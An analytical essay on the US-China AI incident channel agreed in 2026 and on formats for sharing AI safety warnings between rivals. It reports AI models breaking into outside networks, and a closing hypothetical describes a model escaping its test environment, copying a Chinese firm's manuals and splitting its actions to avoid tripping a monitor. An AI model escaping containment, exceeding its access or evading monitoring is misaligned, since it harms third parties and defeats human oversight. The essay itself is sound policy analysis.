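How much a meeting reveals depends on who attends. The diplomats China sent to Geneva in 2024 could not have revealed much about laboratory accidents, even by mistake. Chu's argument could encourage Beijing to send diplomats again, because Chinese officials who read that Washington values the talks as a way to find China's weaknesses have good reason to keep their engineers at home. They also have reason to wonder what an American warning is meant to make them reveal, and they can collect intelligence themselves from the questions Americans ask. If both governments treat the incident channel mainly as a source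 of intelligence, each will share as little through it as possible.

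## How can a warning be passed on without the secrets behind it?

A government can warn a rival about a danger without revealing everything it knows, either by saying that something happened but not how, or by demonstrating the danger on a model that contains no secrets. The possible formats are, in order, a notice that an incident occurred, a notice that a model has crossed a capability threshold, a summary without methods, a demonstration on an older or open model, a full report, and joint testing. Later formats generally give the recipient more to act on and check, but require the sender to give up more. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 is best suited to the shortest formats.

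### From a bare notice to a joint test

In an incident notice, a government tells its rival what an AI system did, when it did it, and that nobody ordered it. The rival can then search its own networks for damage and hold back from retaliating. It can verify only the part of the event that affected its own systems. If an American model entered a Chinese network, the records there should show when the intrusion began and ended. If the model never left its developer's computers, Beijing can't verify any of the account and can do little except ask Chinese laboratories to inspect their own test environments.

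In a threshold notice, one side tells the other that a model can now do something both have agreed to treat as dangerous, such as breaking into an industrial network unaided. This gives the recipient time to repair its defences before such models spread. It also reveals less than a test score. In the earlier example, where the best public models score 65 and gain five points a month, a score of 80 showed that the leader's unreleased model was about three months ahead. A notice that it had passed 70 would show only that it was at least one month ahead.

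Reporting a series of thresholds, such as 70, 75 and 80, would reveal nearly as much as reporting the scores. A leader that wants to protect its secrets therefore has reason to report only one high threshold, but the rival then gets its warning later. The date of a notice also shows roughly when the model reached the threshold. Reporting on fixed dates, such as once a quarter, would hide this, but a rival that is three months behind might catch up while it waited. The rival can't check a notice until the leader's model goes on sale or its own models reach the same level.

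A summary without methods describes what the model was supposed to do, what it did instead and how people found out. The recipient can then look for the same behaviour in its own models. METR's public findings on Anthropic's research come close to this format, since readers got the conclusions without most of the evidence. Those readers had to trust METR, and a Chinese official who received a summary from Washington would likewise have to trust the American government.

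The sender can demonstrate the danger on an older or open-weight model. This lets the recipient see the danger for itself, and rivals are more likely to believe an experiment they can repeat. The demonstration can reveal less about the newest American system than a careless summary would, especially if it uses a Chinese model. But the sender has to hand over the test, and the recipient still can't tell how strongly the newest system shows the same behaviour.

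The recipient can use a full report to change its own training and testing. It can compare the developer's account with those of the victim and any outside investigators, as readers could after the Hugging Face breach, but it can't see what the developer left out. Joint testing reveals more because the recipient's specialists can choose some of the tests and repeat surprising results, but they may also learn a great deal about the model.

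In a simpler version, the two governments would agree on a test, run it separately on their own models and exchange only the conclusions. This protects the models, but each side again has to trust the other's account. A Tsinghua University expert quoted by Concordia AI similarly suggested joint or parallel exercises based on imagined AI emergencies. These would let officials practise without revealing anything about a real system.

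A sender can also use several formats in turn, as OpenAI did when it followed its first announcement of the Hugging Face breach with a full report. A government could send a notice within hours and a summary within weeks, then decide whether to share the rest once the details were less useful to an attacker.

### How the incident channel came about

The American proposal became public on 20 September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to be more transparent with each other. Xinhua said only that the two men had discussed AI issues.

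Presidents Trump and Xi approved the idea at their Washington summit later that week. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published late on 25 September, announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet by November, as quoted by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and the White House said both countries had agreed to use it.

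The Chinese announcement the next day was shorter and kept the ordinary term. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported a communication channel for "AI-related incidents" and a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue and similar forums, according to a Japanese-language Xinhua report (2026).

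The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). This is separate from the AI channel, and it isn't clear which of the two an officer would use if a military AI system malfunctioned.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, saying the two sides would exchange good practice in testing advanced models and would have a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange on testing would go well beyond a warning, so the alert channel and the testing dialogue could carry quite different kinds of information.

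### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said this meeting would advance the AI dialogue. It lasted an hour and also had to cover trade, Iran and farm exports, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), the official Chinese account by Yang and Wang (2026) for Xinhua, has one sentence on AI safety. In it, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump listed superintelligence, agriculture and energy as areas for more cooperation. The account mentions neither the incident channel nor a round of the AI dialogue.

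BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a more substantial result, but the Chinese account doesn't mention guardrails, and Trump argued against strict regulation the same day. BigGo Finance also reports Trump saying that the leaders discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. If that is right, the White House's term "SI incidents" still has no agreed meaning.

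It is uncertain whether the planned exchange took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange, and by early December neither seems to have announced that it had happened. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the trade board the same leaders set up had held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November, Ng reports. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

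### What neither government has defined

Bessent's public descriptions don't make clear which incidents a country would have to report. In September he spoke of incidents that could affect national security, and in November of serious incidents involving a country's own models. Washington might not have had to report the Hugging Face breach, which harmed a company, under the September wording, but it probably would have under the November wording. Neither wording makes clear what should happen when a criminal in a third country misuses a Chinese model that anyone can download. China might say that the model was no longer its own.

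Nobody has said who will staff the line, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent and He negotiated it, but both deal mainly with economic policy. AsiaOne notes that in China, AI is formally a responsibility of the foreign ministry's arms control department. Washington has no equivalent office and divides the work among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and others. A message about an escaped model might therefore go from an American technical office to Chinese diplomats. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that technical experts could again be paired with political officials, as they were at the Geneva talks in 2024.

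The two sides also have no agreed response to an alert. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. At a minimum, the recipient would need to confirm that it received the alert and know whom to ask for more information. A more ambitious agreement could commit it to investigate for a set number of hours before retaliating.

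In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would start with named contacts, classes of incident and emergency procedures. Sun thinks the two sides only have to recognise that they are vulnerable to the same accidents, and don't have to trust each other first.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

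The closest precedent is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. The American and Russian centres operate day and night, and send messages that arms control agreements require. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), a commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy organisation, examines how well this model would suit AI.

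The centres use short messages in a fixed format. Al-Sayed thinks a similar format would be useful for AI, partly because governments would have to settle technical and organisational questions before designing the form. A form also limits what an official can give away. If it has spaces for the time, the place, the type of system and whether the system is still running, the sender doesn't have to decide during a crisis how much to say about the model's training.

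A form could also let the sender admit that it doesn't yet know what happened. AsiaOne reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is important because a misunderstanding is most dangerous in the first hours after an accident, when the sender knows least.

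The comparison with 1987 is weaker when it comes to who holds the information, because the most advanced AI systems belong to companies. Al-Sayed therefore argues that a similar line would be pointless unless governments also regulated those companies and held them accountable for failures. Al-Sayed also worries that talks between governments could draw attention away from the companies' responsibility. That is a fair concern about public accountability, but a notice could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding even if nobody punished the company.

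### Governments know what companies tell them

American developers have few obligations to let the government examine their models, and some recent break-ins by AI systems became public only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed notes that some came to light months after they happened. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that one of its models got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system, the accident could have looked like espionage.

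The Hugging Face breach shows how long a notice might take. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington would have needed at least nine days to tell Beijing whose models were responsible, because OpenAI's staff took that long to make the connection. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days before they did. An incident channel should therefore also let the victim's government ask whether an intrusion came from the other country. Washington might then call its AI companies, and one of them might find an agent it had lost track of.

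Slow reporting by companies also makes silence harder to interpret. Suppose Beijing detects an American AI agent in an important network and thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would send a notice after 90% of accidents, and would falsely claim an accident after 10% of attacks. (The second figure is low because even a false notice admits where the agent came from.) The first row of the table shows what Beijing should conclude:

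| Share of accidents that Washington would report in time | Chance of an accident if a notice arrives | Chance of an accident if none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 75% | 44% |

If companies report so slowly that Washington can send notices in time for only 30% of accidents, Beijing learns less from a notice and much less from silence. The danger is greatest if the true share is 30% but Beijing believes it is 90%. In seven out of ten accidents, no notice would arrive, and Beijing would conclude that there was a 90% chance of an attack. In those cases, having no channel would be safer than having one that Beijing trusted too much. Each government therefore has a reason to tell the other how quickly its companies must report, even if the answer is embarrassing.

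### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China already have direct lines for emergencies, but these have often failed. Lim and Kok report that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States.

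Chinese officials don't want to talk to Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, according to Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne. That may take days or longer, but an AI agent inside a military or power network might leave leaders only minutes to respond.

A written notice avoids part of this problem because Chinese officials can read it and pass it up without replying, whereas a telephone call requires somebody to speak for the government. With an automatic receipt, Washington would at least know that the message had arrived. However, a written format doesn't help much when China is the sender, because a junior official who learned that a Chinese model had broken into an American network would probably still wait for permission to report it. China's leaders would need to approve certain notices in advance so that officials could send them as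 a routine duty.

Reporting routine events could help too. If the two sides exchanged a test message every week and occasional notices of minor incidents, officials would get used to sending and answering them. If the line carried only grave news, officials would get little practice, and sending any message would become a political decision. But frequent notices of small failures would give each side's intelligence services more to study.

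### Preventing a misunderstanding or changing a rival's plans

A notice that prevents an accident from looking like an attack has a different purpose from evidence that persuades a rival to develop AI more carefully. The notice has to arrive quickly, while the recipient is deciding whether to retaliate. The sender needs to say what is happening, that it was unintended and how to stop it. The recipient doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model. Both governments usually want the message to get through, as with accident notices under the 1971 nuclear agreement.

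Evidence meant to change AI development can take weeks to prepare, but it has to convince people who would lose something by believing it. A laboratory director won't postpone a new model just because a duty officer received a short message from Washington. Engineers would have to understand the danger, repeat the experiment if possible and judge whether their own models have the same problem.

The channel as Bessent describes it can carry the first kind of message. It could also carry a threshold notice if both governments agreed on the threshold, and it could perhaps carry a short summary. Demonstrations and full reports need meetings between specialists, which the AI dialogue might provide. Brookings researcher Kyle Chan, cited by EconoTimes, suggests that cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder it.

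If Washington attached a request for slower Chinese AI development to the accident notices it sent over the line, Beijing might start to read every notice as an argument in the AI race. It might then hesitate to act on a warning that only described a loose agent and how to block it. Trump's opposition to strict regulation makes such requests less likely for now. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore interviewed by Lim and Kok, expects the alert system to do little to reduce competition.

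Accident notices could still become evidence over time. If Beijing received one notice in the first year and 12 in the second, it would have some reason to think American companies were losing control of their models more often. But the increase could also mean that companies were running more agents or had become better at noticing accidents. To tell these explanations apart, Beijing would need to know roughly how many agents the companies were running, and the companies would probably prefer to keep that secret.

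### One incident in six formats

Suppose in March 2027 an American company is testing how well an unreleased model can run a simulated power grid. The simulation lacks some figures the model needs. The model gets out of its test environment, enters the computer network of a Chinese company that makes software for power stations, and copies technical manuals. It divides the work into steps so small that none sets off the monitor's alarm. After nine hours an engineer notices unusual traffic, and the American company shuts the model down and informs Washington.

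The company later finds that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks with missing data, whatever source it used. Washington could tell Beijing about the incident in any of these ways:

| Format | What Washington sends | What Beijing can do | What Beijing can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice, the same day | The time of the break-in, the network affected, and a statement that nobody ordered it and that the model is off | Hold back from retaliating; search for damage | The times, against the Chinese company's records |
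| Threshold notice, within a week | News that the model can break into industrial networks unaided | Repair power companies' defences first; prepare for similar Chinese models | Little, beyond the one break-in |
| Summary, after a month | An account of a model that went looking for missing data and avoided its monitor | Ask laboratories to search old test records for similar behaviour | Whether the break-in consisted of many small steps |
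| Demonstration, after two months | A simulation with missing data, ready to run on a Chinese open-weight model | Repeat the experiment and try out remedies | Whether that model also breaks the rules, but not how often the American one does |
| Full report, after the repairs | The training rewards, the monitor's settings and the flaws in the test environment | Correct similar training; learn how to avoid similar monitors | Whether the details fit together and match Chinese records, but not what is missing |
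| Joint test | Supervised access to the repaired model | Choose new tests; learn what the model can do | Most claims about the model they test, but not whether the company uses a different one elsewhere |

The incident notice is enough to prevent a crisis, and it reveals almost nothing beyond what the Chinese company's own records would show. The demonstration is the best way to help Chinese laboratories avoid the same failure without exposing the American model. It can leave out the monitor's settings, which would be the most useful detail to someone trying to get past American safeguards. A laboratory that sees its own model search for forbidden data can work out, without being told, that it should change the rewards.

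Suppose the engineer had caught the model before it left the American company's network. Nobody in China would have seen an intrusion, so a notice would have no misunderstanding to prevent, and there would be no Chinese records to compare it with. Washington might reasonably decide that the channel didn't require one. But the flaw in training would be the same, and a Chinese laboratory that used similar rewards would be in just as much danger. In that case, the demonstration would be the first format in the table that gave Beijing something it could check.
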